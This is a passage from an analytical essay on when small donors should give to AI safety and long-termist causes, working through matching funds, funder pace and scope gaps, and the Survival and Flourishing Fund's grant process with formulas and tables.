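Here g is the value of a dollar to the fund and h is its value in Open Philanthropy's next best use. When EA Funds, which runs both funds, announced the match, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy said the money would probably have gone to other long-termist grants otherwise. The match therefore brought new money to the fund but probably none to long-termist work as a whole.

Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, worked through two cases in the comments on EA Funds' *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. If the matching money would otherwise do 90 percent as much good per dollar as it does at the fund, a matched dollar does 1.2 times as much good as an unmatched one. If it would do only 10 percent as much, a matched dollar does 2.8 times as much good. If the matching money would do 1.5 times as much good elsewhere, the gift does no net good, because each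 dollar given pulls $2 away from a better use.

Donors could only guess at the value of h. Caleb Parikh, who led EA Funds, thought the match was some evidence that Open Philanthropy considered its alternatives worse. A commenter replied that the match might be a parting gift to a fund that did not meet the new bar. Zabel had warned against reading the match as a strong endorsement.

The cap also affected how much a donor's gift added to the total match. Donors to the Long-Term Future Fund used up the whole match by 21 December, more than a month before the deadline. They would almost certainly have done so without any one small gift, so Open Philanthropy would have paid the full $3.5 million anyway. A dollar given in September brought the fund $2 in matching money sooner, but left someone else's dollar unmatched in December. The EA Infrastructure Fund's match looked unlikely to be used up,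 so an extra dollar there probably brought in $2 that the fund wouldn't otherwise have received.

### Whether to give in August, December or February

Oliver Habryka, another Long-Term Future Fund manager, thought donating at the end of August was substantially better than in December. More and larger funders would probably have stepped in by December, while some good applications couldn't wait. Many came from people who had just finished a research training programme and wanted to continue their projects.

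Parikh guessed that $100 at the end of August was as useful to the fund as $140 three months later, or $350 after the match ended. These figures were mostly gut impressions. By his estimates, a dollar given three months later was worth 1/1.4, or 0.71, of a dollar given in August. The $350 figure includes the loss of the match, which tripled each gift, so an unmatched dollar in February was worth 3/3.5, or 0.86, of an unmatched dollar in August.

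This table applies the formula 3g − 2h to the matched gifts:

| Date of gift | Value of a dollar to the fund (g) | Good done if h is 0.5 | Good done if h is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 2023, matched | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| End of November, matched | 0.71 | 1.14 | 0.34 |
| End of February 2024, unmatched | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

August is the best month to give in both columns. If Open Philanthropy's alternative is worth 0.9, a matched gift in November is worse than an unmatched one in February, because by November the matching money would otherwise go to better grants. Giving before a deadline is therefore not always better than giving after it.

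The calculation assumes that the match never fills up. Because it did fill up, we can instead compare a matched August gift with a world in which Open Philanthropy pays its $2 in December anyway. If we take Parikh's three-month figure of 0.71 as the value of money in December, the gift does 1 + 2 × (1 − 0.71), or about 1.6 units of good, whatever the value of h.

Tyler Maule, a donor, doubted that waiting three months could do so much harm. If it did, he argued, regular donors should give earlier or borrow to give, and the fund could pay researchers half their grants now and the rest later. A fund manager answered that alerting donors was the first step towards getting donations sooner, and that splitting grants would cause many problems. For example, a researcher with three months of funding may spend much of that time looking for a job.

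Zhang was less sure of any number because the appeal itself would change it. Without an appeal, Zhang would probably have preferred $10,000 immediately to $20,000 in December. But if other donors responded to the appeal quickly, the urgency would disappear. Unlike in GiveWell's 2014 example, where Alice and Bob each wanted to give last, giving first became more valuable the more other people waited.

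By 13 September, two weeks after the appeal, donors had given or firmly promised the fund about $1.1 million, which the match would bring to $3.3 million. That was enough for everything in the $1 million tier and about half of the $5 million tier. Zhang, who signs as Linch (2023), wrote that the fund was no longer very short of money for the next six months, though it could still use more. Donors had given only about $180,000 more when the Long-Term Future Fund published a list of near misses about three months after the appeal. They gave the remaining $470,000 eligible for the match by 21 December, in the season when many people make their yearly donations.

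The near misses, again fictionalised, included a software engineer with seven years' experience who needed $50,000 for six months to move into AI safety, and a researcher who needed $7,000 to finish a paper on how AI models could learn social norms. A small donor could still have paid for projects like these in full that winter.

The fund's managers have since moved on to other work, and a new fund with a similar purpose has replaced it, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

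### Who could respond

A donor who had given away all their savings in early 2022 had only new income to give in 2023, while one who had kept some could pay for projects that regrantors would probably have funded a year earlier. Todd had imagined small donors saving in case the large fortunes ran out, and the need for such savings arose much sooner than he expected.

There is little evidence on how many donors did this. EA Funds didn't report how many people answered its appeal, how much each gave, or whether the money came from savings. Zhang thought some regular donors had brought their gifts forward, which would leave less for later. One donor who had just set up a recurring gift changed it to a lump sum of $13,300 after learning how urgent the need was. Another person had $300,000 to $400,000 ready but kept it because they worried that AI safety work was helping to advance AI capabilities.

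Savings could also have shrunk. EA Funds thought its donations had fallen partly because technology shares and cryptocurrencies had done badly, so some small donors had probably lost money along with Moskovitz and Tuna. If savings lose 20 percent, the next year's projects must do 25 percent more good per dollar to make up for the loss.

It is easy to overrate saving in hindsight. Suppose that a donor in early 2022 expected a gift to do 10 percent less good a year later in normal times, but 50 percent more after a crash in funding. Ignoring investment returns, waiting is better only if the chance of a crash, p, satisfies

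1.5p + 0.9(1 − p) > 1

which means p must be above one in six. If a crash would double the value of a gift, one in eleven is enough. Few people would have put the chance that FTX would fail within the year that high. The fall in share prices was easier to see, and Open Philanthropy had already cut its plans for global health giving by the middle of 2022. A donor who noticed that might reasonably have kept some money back, though without any idea how large the gap would be.

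Good Ventures' assets later recovered half of what they had lost, according to Open Philanthropy. That put them at about three-quarters of their earlier level, so a donor who waited too long for the bar to peak could have missed the chance to give when funding was scarcest.

For some projects, help in 2023 came too late. The Long-Term Future Fund made its appeal more than nine months after FTX collapsed, which is longer than many of its grants lasted. One person who applied in April was still waiting in the summer and had written twice without an answer. The founder of AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, said dealing with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to close it, but didn't say whether lack of money was the reason. Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 helping individual FTX grantees change careers. The funders didn't report how many projects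 closed, so nobody can say how many a small donor with savings might have kept going that winter.

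## A slow year, its gaps and the catch-up, 2024 and 2025

Good Ventures' assets were recovering by 2024, but money for AI safety still fell short in two ways. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund technical research on AI safety and could afford to, but it spent slowly, which left a *pace gap*. Good Ventures also decided to stop funding several fields, which left *scope gaps*. A small donor that year might have found equally good projects in either gap, but had much more reason to give quickly to those in the pace gap.

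### Too slow, in hindsight

Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024. About half of that seems to have gone to better tests of what AI agents can do, which left around $25 million for everything else. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in its annual review that this rate of spending had been "too slow".

Berger blamed part of the slow year on hiring. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed these grants, moved to tracking AI capabilities in 2024. Open Philanthropy tried and failed to hire a senior outsider with long experience in technical safety, and Peter Favaloro took over late in the year. Open Philanthropy also had nobody clearly responsible for its work on preventing the theft of AI models, although it had recognised early on that this mattered.

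The other cause was disappointment with what earlier technical grants had achieved. AI models had since become capable enough for researchers to test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems, so the same money could buy more useful research. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had been slow to notice this change.

A shortage of staff raises μ, the extra good the funder could do if it could approve one more dollar of grants. An outdated view of a field is a different problem, because the funder may turn down good projects even when it has staff free to judge them. Vasco Grilo's argument about equal marginal returns assumes funders don't make this kind of mistake. A small donor who had noticed the research improving could have done better than Open Philanthropy by acting on that judgment, without knowing of any unusual projects.

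But small donors couldn't read this admission until early 2025, when Open Philanthropy was already inviting proposals to close the gap. In 2024 they had only hints. Late that year, Benjamin Todd wrote that Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding technical nonprofits such as FAR AI, partly because it had struggled to hire.

### The fields Good Ventures left

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not enter new ones in the near term. It said its rapid expansion had "stretched us too thin", since each new field took up its leaders' time and energy. It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff hadn't made the decision and that it didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

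The announcement didn't name the fields. Todd later grouped the ones in and around AI safety:

- many Republican-leaning think tanks working on AI policy
- questions beyond keeping AI under control, such as whether AI systems could matter morally (often called "digital minds") and how to regulate explosive economic growth
- the rationality community, including the forum LessWrong, its parent organisation Lightcone, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute
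- outreach to high school students

Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore digital minds as a field, so Good Ventures was declining to start funding many of the researchers in it. Good Ventures also withdrew from areas unrelated to AI, such as work on the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates.

The fields Good Ventures left had received less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking. Open Philanthropy directed roughly $650 million in 2024, about 85 percent of it from Good Ventures, so the withdrawals came to less than about $28 million a year across all causes. Open Philanthropy's giving to technical AI safety rose by $111 million the following year. The pace gap was probably larger in dollars than the withdrawals, although the 5 percent doesn't count money Good Ventures might have given to fields it decided not to enter.

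Todd guessed that organisations in the excluded categories had access to only about a quarter of philanthropic AI safety funding, and that they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round.

### Were good proposals scarcer than money?

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, thought more funding was available for right-of-centre groups than people assumed. Good Ventures had said that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but Muehlhauser's team advised more than 20 other donors, and millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for such work. After years of searching, the team had found only a few proposals that it thought would reduce catastrophic risks from AI well enough to recommend.

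He also said that over the previous year Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to organisations working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding. But those donors made their own decisions and turned down most of his team's recommendations.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wasn't persuaded. He thought Open Philanthropy didn't know many of the people who could do good right-of-centre work, partly because of its own and Good Ventures' earlier choices. He also argued that people are less likely to start groups to do this work when the field's largest funder won't support them. Muehlhauser asked him to refer promising people to Open Philanthropy's call for proposals.

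Habryka and Muehlhauser may both have been right. A shortage of money can cause a shortage of good proposals two years later, because few people leave a job to found an organisation they don't expect anyone to fund. Neither man was neutral, since Habryka had lost funding himself and Muehlhauser was defending his own team's record.

The best choice for a small donor depends on who is closer to the truth. If proposals are scarce and several large donors are waiting for them, a gift to an established right-of-centre group may only replace money from one of those donors, which would make the offset share high even though Good Ventures isn't involved. If potential founders are holding back for lack of money, the most useful gift might be $15,000 that lets someone spend three months planning a new group. Todd's other categories may differ, since Muehlhauser's claim about scarce proposals covered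 only right-of-centre policy.

### When to fill each kind of gap

A pace gap closes when the large funder hires enough people or changes its mind, while a scope gap stays open until the funder reverses its decision or other donors fill the gap.

Suppose a small donor can choose between two projects, each worth 10 units of good per dollar. One is technical research that the large funder will fund within two years, after which the best project left in that field will be worth 7 units per dollar. The other is in a field the large funder excludes, where the best remaining project gets 3 percent less valuable each year. Investments return 7 percent a year.

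| | Give now | Save and give in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Pace gap | 10.0 | 7 × 1.07² = 8.0 |
| Scope gap | 10.0 | 10 × 0.97² × 1.07² = 10.8 |

By waiting, the donor loses 20 percent in the pace gap and gains 8 percent in the scope gap. If they want to support both fields over time, they should start with the technical research.

The scope gap could also close unexpectedly. If the gap's best remaining project would then also be worth 7, waiting is better only while the chance of closure within two years is below about 28 percent. Part of the gap did close. In October 2025, about sixteen months after the withdrawals, Open Philanthropy said that Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy grants case by case. By 2026, according to Manifund, Moskovitz was helping to fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main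 round and Lightcone Commons, so some of his money could reach fields that Good Ventures' leaders had no time to study.

A grantee may also need money sooner than the rest of its field. When a funder that supplied 80 percent of a group's income leaves, the group may have only months to replace that money. If the group closes, the scope gap remains, but a donor who arrives two years later has to start again with new people.

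Todd saw a reason to give quickly because he thought other donors would probably cover the most pressing gaps better within a couple of years. One reader said that Todd's post had convinced them to sell an extra $200,000 of their OpenAI shares so they could give more soon. Whether that was right depends on how much the shares grow as well as how quickly the gaps are filled. If the best remaining project becomes 30 percent less valuable, savings have to grow by 43 percent to make up for it. That is a lot for an index fund over two years, but not necessarily for shares in a fast-growing AI company.

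### Advice from inside Open Philanthropy

In December 2024, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team argued, in a personal capacity, that individuals could do more than replace a large funder's money. The post recommended four kinds of work:

- organisations that would be less effective if a major funder paid for all or most of their work
- events, individual projects and career changes that major funders can't find or judge in time
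- political campaigns and committees, where the law limits the size of each gift
- fields that major funders have chosen not to support

Only the need for speed depends entirely on how fast Open Philanthropy makes grants. Legal limits on political gifts will remain however many people it hires, and an organisation that needs independence from one funder will probably go on needing it.

The author thought people who already work in AI safety were especially well placed to give to it. They hear about projects early, can judge them better than most donors, and can often pay within days. Other people could give through a fund, which takes less time and may bring tax advantages, although some funds can't support political work.

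However, the author wasn't giving that year. They kept coming across very good projects that Open Philanthropy and other funders couldn't support, or couldn't support fast enough, and expected to find one in the next few years that deserved tens of thousands of dollars.

This looks odd next to advice about gaps that needed filling at once. But the author was saving in order to be fast, and that can be reasonable for someone who hears about many projects. Say that an ordinary gift now does 1 unit of good. A donor who saves looks for an exceptional project for three years, and if none turns up, makes an ordinary gift that by then does 0.8, after investment returns. If P is the chance of finding an exceptional project worth 3, saving is better when

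3P + 0.8(1 − P) > 1

which requires P to be above 9 percent, or about 3 percent a year. If exceptional projects are worth only 1.5, the chance must be about 11 percent a year.

A grantmaker could easily beat both figures. Someone who knows the field only through its newsletters might not beat either, and should probably make the ordinary gift now. Copying the author's decision to save without having their contacts would be a mistake.

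### The catch-up

Open Philanthropy announced its expansion in February 2025. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered roughly $40 million over five months, with substantially more available if the applications were good enough. That alone is about $8 million a month, twice the average for 2024. According to *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, the call covered 21 research areas and was partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding. Applicants first submitted only a 300-word statement.

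Demand was evidently large. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) later reported that its technical safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. It had also changed its approval process so staff could move faster. It now believed technical safety lacked money and skilled people more than it lacked promising lines of research.

The technical figures are easy to confuse with the larger totals that Coefficient Giving published in 2026, which add security and fieldbuilding:

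| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4 times |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1 times |
| Security and fieldbuilding (the difference) | $122 million | $194 million | 1.6 times |

The last row assumes that the larger totals include all the technical grants. If so, security and fieldbuilding grew much more slowly than technical grants, from a much higher starting point. A donor who saw only the combined total for 2024 would have had little idea how small the technical part was.

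The expansion changed what a small gift to a technical researcher could do. Suppose a donor gave $20,000 in November 2024 to a researcher with a good idea and no employer. The researcher could work for a few months and then apply to the new call with early results. The gift would have let them start earlier and perhaps submit a stronger application. By March the researcher could apply without the donor's help, and the same $20,000 might only have saved Open Philanthropy money.

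It is much less clear how far the value of another dollar fell. In Carl Shulman's simple model, a dollar's value halves whenever the field's funding doubles. If other funders gave $50 million to technical safety in each year, total funding rose from $96 million to $207 million, which would cut the value of another dollar by 54 percent if the opportunities had stayed the same. But Berger thought the returns to technical research were growing and would keep growing over the next few years. If they had doubled in 2025, they would have made up for most of the fall.

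Berger admitted that it was too early to tell how the expansion would work out. The rise in spending shows that Open Philanthropy found many more grants it wanted to make, but it doesn't show that the grants it had missed in 2024 were as good.

### Two to five times as cost-effective

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy appealed for more donors. It said it could typically recommend grants to them that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. The appeal, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), gave four reasons:

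1. Good Ventures sometimes declined outstanding projects, including some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy.
2. Many organisations needed a wider range of donors. A group working on European policy, for example, benefits from having recognisably European funders.
3. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had blind spots, and supplied so much of the money that few others could correct them.
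4. The whole field was underfunded. Philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limiting climate change, by Open Philanthropy's estimate.

The comparison is only with Good Ventures' marginal grants. Some of its best grants may well have done more good per dollar than anything Open Philanthropy could still offer to outside donors.

The general lack of funding can't explain the multiple. If every part of the field is equally short of money, an outside donor's dollar does about as much good as Good Ventures' next one, so the multiple is about 1. The climate comparison is even less informative, because a large field can still have excellent uses for more money. An outside donor does better only by funding something Good Ventures can't, won't or hasn't yet thought to fund.

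Open Philanthropy knew both sets of grants better than almost anyone, so its estimate deserves some weight. But it was also trying to attract donors, and it gave a range without a calculation. The estimate was for grants its own staff had picked for a particular donor, so the multiple may not apply to someone who chooses a well-known AI safety charity on their own.

### What a cap on one funder's share does

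Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees wanted to get less than half of their money from any single source. This can create an implicit match, in which another donor's dollar lets the grantee accept more from Good Ventures.

Suppose a policy group could use $2 million this year and will take at most half of its income from Good Ventures, which is willing to pay that half.

| Raised from other donors | Good Ventures gives | Total income | What another $1,000 from outside does |
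|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | $600,000 | $1.2 million | Adds $2,000 |
| $900,000 | $900,000 | $1.8 million | Adds $2,000 |
| $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | Replaces $1,000 from Good Ventures |

The offset share is −1 until the gap is full, because each outside dollar brings in another from Good Ventures. Then it jumps to 1. If the group allows one funder to supply up to a share k of its income, each outside dollar lets that funder give another k/(1 − k) dollars. That is 50 cents with a cap of one third and $4 with a cap of 80 percent.

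As with Open Philanthropy's 2023 match, the matching dollar would otherwise have done some good elsewhere. At a 50 percent cap, the earlier formula for the good done by a gift becomes

2g − h

with g as the value of a dollar to the group and h as its value in Good Ventures' marginal grant. If g equals h, the result is just h, and the match has added nothing. If g is 1.5 times h, the gift does twice as much good as a marginal Good Ventures dollar, and if g is 3 times h, it does five times as much. So the whole range of 2 to 5 could come from capped groups that are only 1.5 to 3 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Open Philanthropy didn't say that it had worked out the range this way.

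The match also depends on Good Ventures having more to give. If it had decided to give the group a fixed $600,000, outside donations beyond $600,000 would attract no more money from it that year. They might still help at the next renewal, by showing that the group could take a larger grant without depending on one funder. A donor hoping to trigger an implicit match should therefore ask when the group will next negotiate with Good Ventures, and try to give before then.

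Explicit matches are easier to use because donors know the rate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's pledges, for example, might add 0.5, 1 or 3 dollars for every outside dollar. With an implicit match, only the grantee and the large funder may know whether the cap is limiting the grant. Open Philanthropy also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to help grantees diversify their funding, and it invited people giving more than $250,000 a year to contact it about them.

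### A fund that got there earlier

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) began in September 2023, when Open Philanthropy was still spending slowly on technical research. JueYan Zhang, a former hedge fund manager, runs it with money from several donors. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* describes it as built to act quickly across governance, technical research and the testing of AI systems.

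According to Schmidt Sciences' profile *JueYan Zhang*, the fund had already paid out more than $7 million when it had raised just over $10 million. It has since raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants. Its grants through Manifund's platform averaged about $100,000 per project. According to Manifund, the fund has about one full-time person on staff.

Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow, and said it was glad that AISTOF had been funding technical safety independently before Coefficient's own expansion in 2025. This praise doesn't show what AISTOF's grants achieved.

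AISTOF could move early because it didn't need to fill the whole gap. One person with a few million dollars can support a few dozen projects without building the team that Open Philanthropy needed to spend $157 million. Open Philanthropy would probably have funded some of AISTOF's projects in 2025 anyway, but AISTOF let them start a year or more earlier. That matters because researchers in the field build on each other's results.

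Open Philanthropy's expansion then reduced AISTOF's advantage in technical research, but a fund that isn't tied to one field can shift to others. That is harder for a small donor who knows mostly about technical researchers.

### Below $250,000 a year

People who give $2,000 or $20,000 a year don't get a portfolio of grants picked for them. The thresholds for personal advice have fallen, at least in AI safety, but even the lowest is far more than most individuals can give. In June 2024, Open Philanthropy invited enquiries from people giving over $1 million a year. The staff member writing that December mentioned $500,000, and the figure in the October 2025 appeal was $250,000.

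Longview Philanthropy's pooled *Frontier AI Fund* also has a threshold, offering its report on past grants to people considering gifts of over $100,000. The fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million, leaving about 45 percent unspent. Keeping a reserve for urgent projects makes sense, but a donor who gives to a fund to fill a gap left by slow funders should check how quickly that fund spends. AISTOF has no formal way to donate, and Manifund suggests contacting Zhang directly.

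Longview also had a fund open to everyone, which it is now closing. In 2025, 2,171 people gave $1.5 million to it, or about $700 each. Small donors can still choose projects or regrantors on Manifund's own platform, or give to the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the launch announcement, argues that many institutional funders don't make first grants of around $25,000, although later and larger grants depend on them. A few friends could fund a grant of that size together.

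If a cap on the share of income a group accepts from one funder is limiting what it can take from Good Ventures, a $500 gift from an individual makes room for as much per dollar as $500,000 from a foundation. Before giving, the donor can ask the group what share of its income comes from its largest funder, whether it has set a limit on that share, and whether that funder would give more if others did. If the funder would not, there is no implicit match.

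Other advantages carry over less well to small donors. A right-of-centre think tank may need a well-known conservative donor whose name reassures politicians. Fifty strangers giving $100 each can't provide that, though they make the think tank less dependent on one source of money. Legal limits on campaign gifts favour small donors, since a foundation can't contribute and a billionaire can give a candidate no more than anyone else.

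Scope gaps are probably the easiest to find without private advice, because funders' withdrawals become public and may last a year or more. Judging which groups in an excluded field are good is harder, because Good Ventures' decision to leave the field is little evidence about any one of them. A donor with $5,000 and no contacts in the field could also enter a donor lottery for a 1 in 50 chance of giving $250,000. A winner would have enough to ask Open Philanthropy's advisers for help, at least for that year.

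## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announced totals and published shortfalls, 2019 to 2026

A donor without contacts in the field can also rely on the judgment of a large funder's evaluators. Before each round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimates how much it will give, and afterwards it reports the total. After its 2024 round, it also published which applicants would have received more if the budget had been bigger.

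### From value curves to grants

SFF calls its evaluators *recommenders*, and there were twelve in 2025. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, its S-process ("S" for "simulation") runs roughly as follows:

1. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant grows.
2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
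3. Jaan Tallinn, the funder, draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
4. Software simulates how the money would be divided. Tallinn's curves determine each recommender's share, and the recommender's curves determine where that share goes.
5. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

Take a round with one recommender and two applicants. The recommender thinks applicant A's first dollar is worth 10 units of good, and that each further $100,000 lowers the value of the next dollar by 2. Applicant B starts at 8 and loses 1 per $100,000. The software gives each dollar to whichever applicant has the higher value at that point:

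| Budget | Applicant A | Applicant B | Value of the next dollar (the bar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | 8 |
| $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | 6 |
| $700,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 | 4 |
| $1 million | $400,000 | $600,000 | 2 |

B gets nothing from the smallest budget but more than half of the largest, because its curve falls more slowly.

A large SFF grant is weak evidence that the recommenders agreed, because SFF designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. In 2025 it recommended $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Three recommenders on a track concerned with human freedom accounted for $1.561 million of that, and the six on the main track accounted for $46,000.

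SFF partly corrects for this with an artificial recommender that averages everyone's curves. This recommender accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a technical research group.

Tallinn's choice of which recommenders to trust also matters a great deal. In 2025, each of the three Freedom Track recommenders directed about $4.7 million, compared with $2.5 million for each main-track recommender and $0.6 million for each of the three Fairness Track recommenders.

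### Grants that arrive before the round ends

A round takes six to eight months, so the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also makes *speculation grants*. According to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 people had a combined budget of roughly $20 million for these grants in early 2025. Each of them can approve a grant alone, in principle within a week of the request. Applicants now need a speculation grant to be sure that the main round will consider them.

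SFF later subtracts this money from what the round recommends. If an applicant has already received Y and the round recommends Z, SFF pays a further

max(0, Z − Y)

A speculation grant is an advance that the applicant keeps even if the round's final recommendation is smaller. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety had already received $433,911 when its final recommendation came to $289,000. About 18 percent of the total recommended that year had already reached grantees through speculation grants.

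SFF's "speculators" have a reason to give first. In SFF's example, Alice spends $50,000 of a $200,000 budget on one grant. The round's recommenders later judge that grant to have been as valuable as $33,000 spent as well as the round's best dollar. Tallinn decides how much to put into refilling budgets, which in this example comes to three times the assessed value, so Alice gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 to direct. If the recommenders had valued the grant at $10,000, she would have $180,000. The refills reverse the giver's dilemma (whoever gives last keeps the most money for other things), but only for people spending Tallinn's money.

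### Estimates and results

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives an estimate and a result for every round from 2019 to 2024. The table also includes 2025, and its last column divides each result by the midpoint of the estimated range.

| Round | Estimate ($ million) | Result ($ million) | Result ÷ middle of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, fourth quarter | 1–2 | 2.01 | 1.3 |
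| 2020, first half | 0.8–1.5 | 1.82 | 1.6 |
| 2020, second half | 2.5–3 | 3.63 | 1.3 |
| 2021, first half | 9–10 | 9.76 | 1.0 |
| 2021, second half | 8–12 | 9.61 | 1.0 |
| 2022, first half | 5–10 | 8.06 | 1.1 |
| 2022, second half | 8 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 2023, first half | 10 | 21 | 2.1 |
| 2023, second half | 9–21 | 21.29 | 1.4 |
| 2024, main round | 5–15 | 19.86 | 2.0 |
| 2024, AI chip safeguards | 1–4 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
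| 2025 | 10–20 | 34.33 | 2.3 |

No round's total fell below its estimated range, and nine of the twelve exceeded it, three of them by less than $300,000. The late 2023 total includes $9.62 million that another programme, Lightspeed Grants, had organised. Without that money, the round would have been in the lower half of its range.

A small donor who takes the estimate at face value will therefore tend to expect too high a bar. In the two-applicant example, a donor who expects a budget of $400,000 thinks the next dollar will be worth 6. If the funder gives $700,000 instead, the next dollar is worth only 4.

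That assumes the applicants are no better than the donor expected. Benjamin Todd, who was a recommender in 2024, wrote that SFF exceeded its target that year in response to attractive opportunities. If good applicants cause the overshoot, the bar may hardly fall, and SFF behaves more like a funder with a fixed bar than its announced budgets suggest. The rules for speculation grants support this reading, since they mention an option for Tallinn to hold money back in the simulation. The totals alone can't show how much of the overshoot came from better applicants and how much from a lower bar.

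Most of the 2025 overshoot came from the Freedom Track, whose recommenders directed $13.99 million when SFF had expected $2–4 million. The Fairness Track's total was slightly below its expected range. Someone who predicted SFF's overall total exactly could still have been badly wrong about funding for a particular kind of project.

SFF estimated $20–40 million in grants for 2026, including $14–28 million in the main round. It planned to announce recommendations for the main round in September and for its three themed rounds in November. If the total were 1.4 times the midpoint of the estimate, as has been typical, it would be a little over $40 million. But seven years of data from a growing fund are weak evidence for that multiplier, and the themed rounds were new.

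### Tallinn's pledge

Tallinn also made a personal pledge for 2020 to 2024. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020) committed him to giving at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, each year. He counted what he calls "endpoint grants", roughly money that reaches the people doing the work.

Tallinn met the commitment every year, according to his overviews from *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview* (2021) to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025).

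| Year | Pledged minimum ($ million) | Given ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2 | 4.3 |
| 2021 | 14.4 | 22 |
| 2022 | 19.9 | 23 |
| 2023 | 23.8 | 44 |
| 2024 | 42 | 51 |

Tallinn gave about $144 million in total, against a minimum of roughly $102 million. He came closest to the minimum in 2022, when ether fell as low as $993.64, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* (2023). The minimum was still higher that year than in 2021, when ether's lowest price was even lower. Donors who feared that the cryptocurrency crash would cut Tallinn's giving, as it had cut the FTX Future Fund's, could have calculated a lower limit on what he would give.

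The pledge was less useful as a forecast. The minimum rose about twentyfold in four years solely because of ether's price, and in 2023 Tallinn gave 85 percent more than he had promised, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024). His giving also didn't match SFF's rounds. The two rounds in 2024 totaled about $24 million, less than half of what he gave that year. Some of the difference may be late payments from earlier rounds, but SFF also has a committee that makes grants without applications. An applicant underfunded in one round may still get money from Tallinn another way.

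The limit on Jaan Tallinn's giving seems to have changed over those years. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022), he wrote that the S-process couldn't by itself handle the amount he would owe if ether's price held. By 2025, he said SFF's money was "getting ridiculously contested". A small donor's dollar probably replaced less of his money by then, because good applicants were competing for a limited sum.

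No new pledge followed. When asked whether he had an endgame plan, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive, Tallinn said he had none. He said his expectations were uncertain, and even if he knew that money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious what to spend it on. Small donors therefore have no published minimum to rely on when they might most want to know whether he will spend faster.

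### Who would have received the next $5 million

The value curves show how applicants that Good Ventures wouldn't fund could face a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as others, as Todd estimated. Suppose SFF funds applicants only until their next dollar is worth 6, and an applicant that Good Ventures excludes relies on SFF to reach that point. Good Ventures might fund another group until its next dollar is worth 4, or even 2, in which case SFF adds nothing. The excluded applicant faces a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high, although SFF applies the same standard to both. Todd's figure is one evaluator's estimate, given without a calculation, but he was a main-track recommender, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and had seen the applications from both kinds of group.

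After the round, SFF ran the simulation again with another $5 million and another $10 million to divide. It published the results so that other donors could fill the gaps, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). These are some of the entries:

| Organisation | From $5 million more | From $10 million more |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $320,000 | $640,000 |
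| Palisade Research | $250,000 | $410,000 |
| MATS Research | $220,000 | $440,000 |
| FAR AI | $110,000 | $260,000 |
| METR | $0 | $120,000 |

The second column includes the first, so the Center for AI Safety would have received a total of $640,000 from the larger sum. A $5,000 donation to any of these groups would fill only a small part of its funding gap.

An amount in the first column is a reason to look at a group early, but donors need not rule out a group with a zero, because SFF left out any sum that was both under $100,000 and under 10 percent of what the applicant had asked for. The published amounts add up to only about $2.9 million of the first $5 million, so METR may well have been due a sum too small for SFF to publish.

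Todd warned that the list "isn't super reliable", because the recommenders had thought less about money beyond the actual budget. They had to get the curves right near the grants they were making, but for amounts well above the budget, a curve may be little more than a guess that nobody expected to use.

The list also combines the views of people who disagree. Todd would have been happy to see SecureBio, a biosecurity group, get $1 million for its main organisation instead of the roughly $250,000 it received. With $10 million more to distribute, the simulation added only $210,000 across two SecureBio entries.

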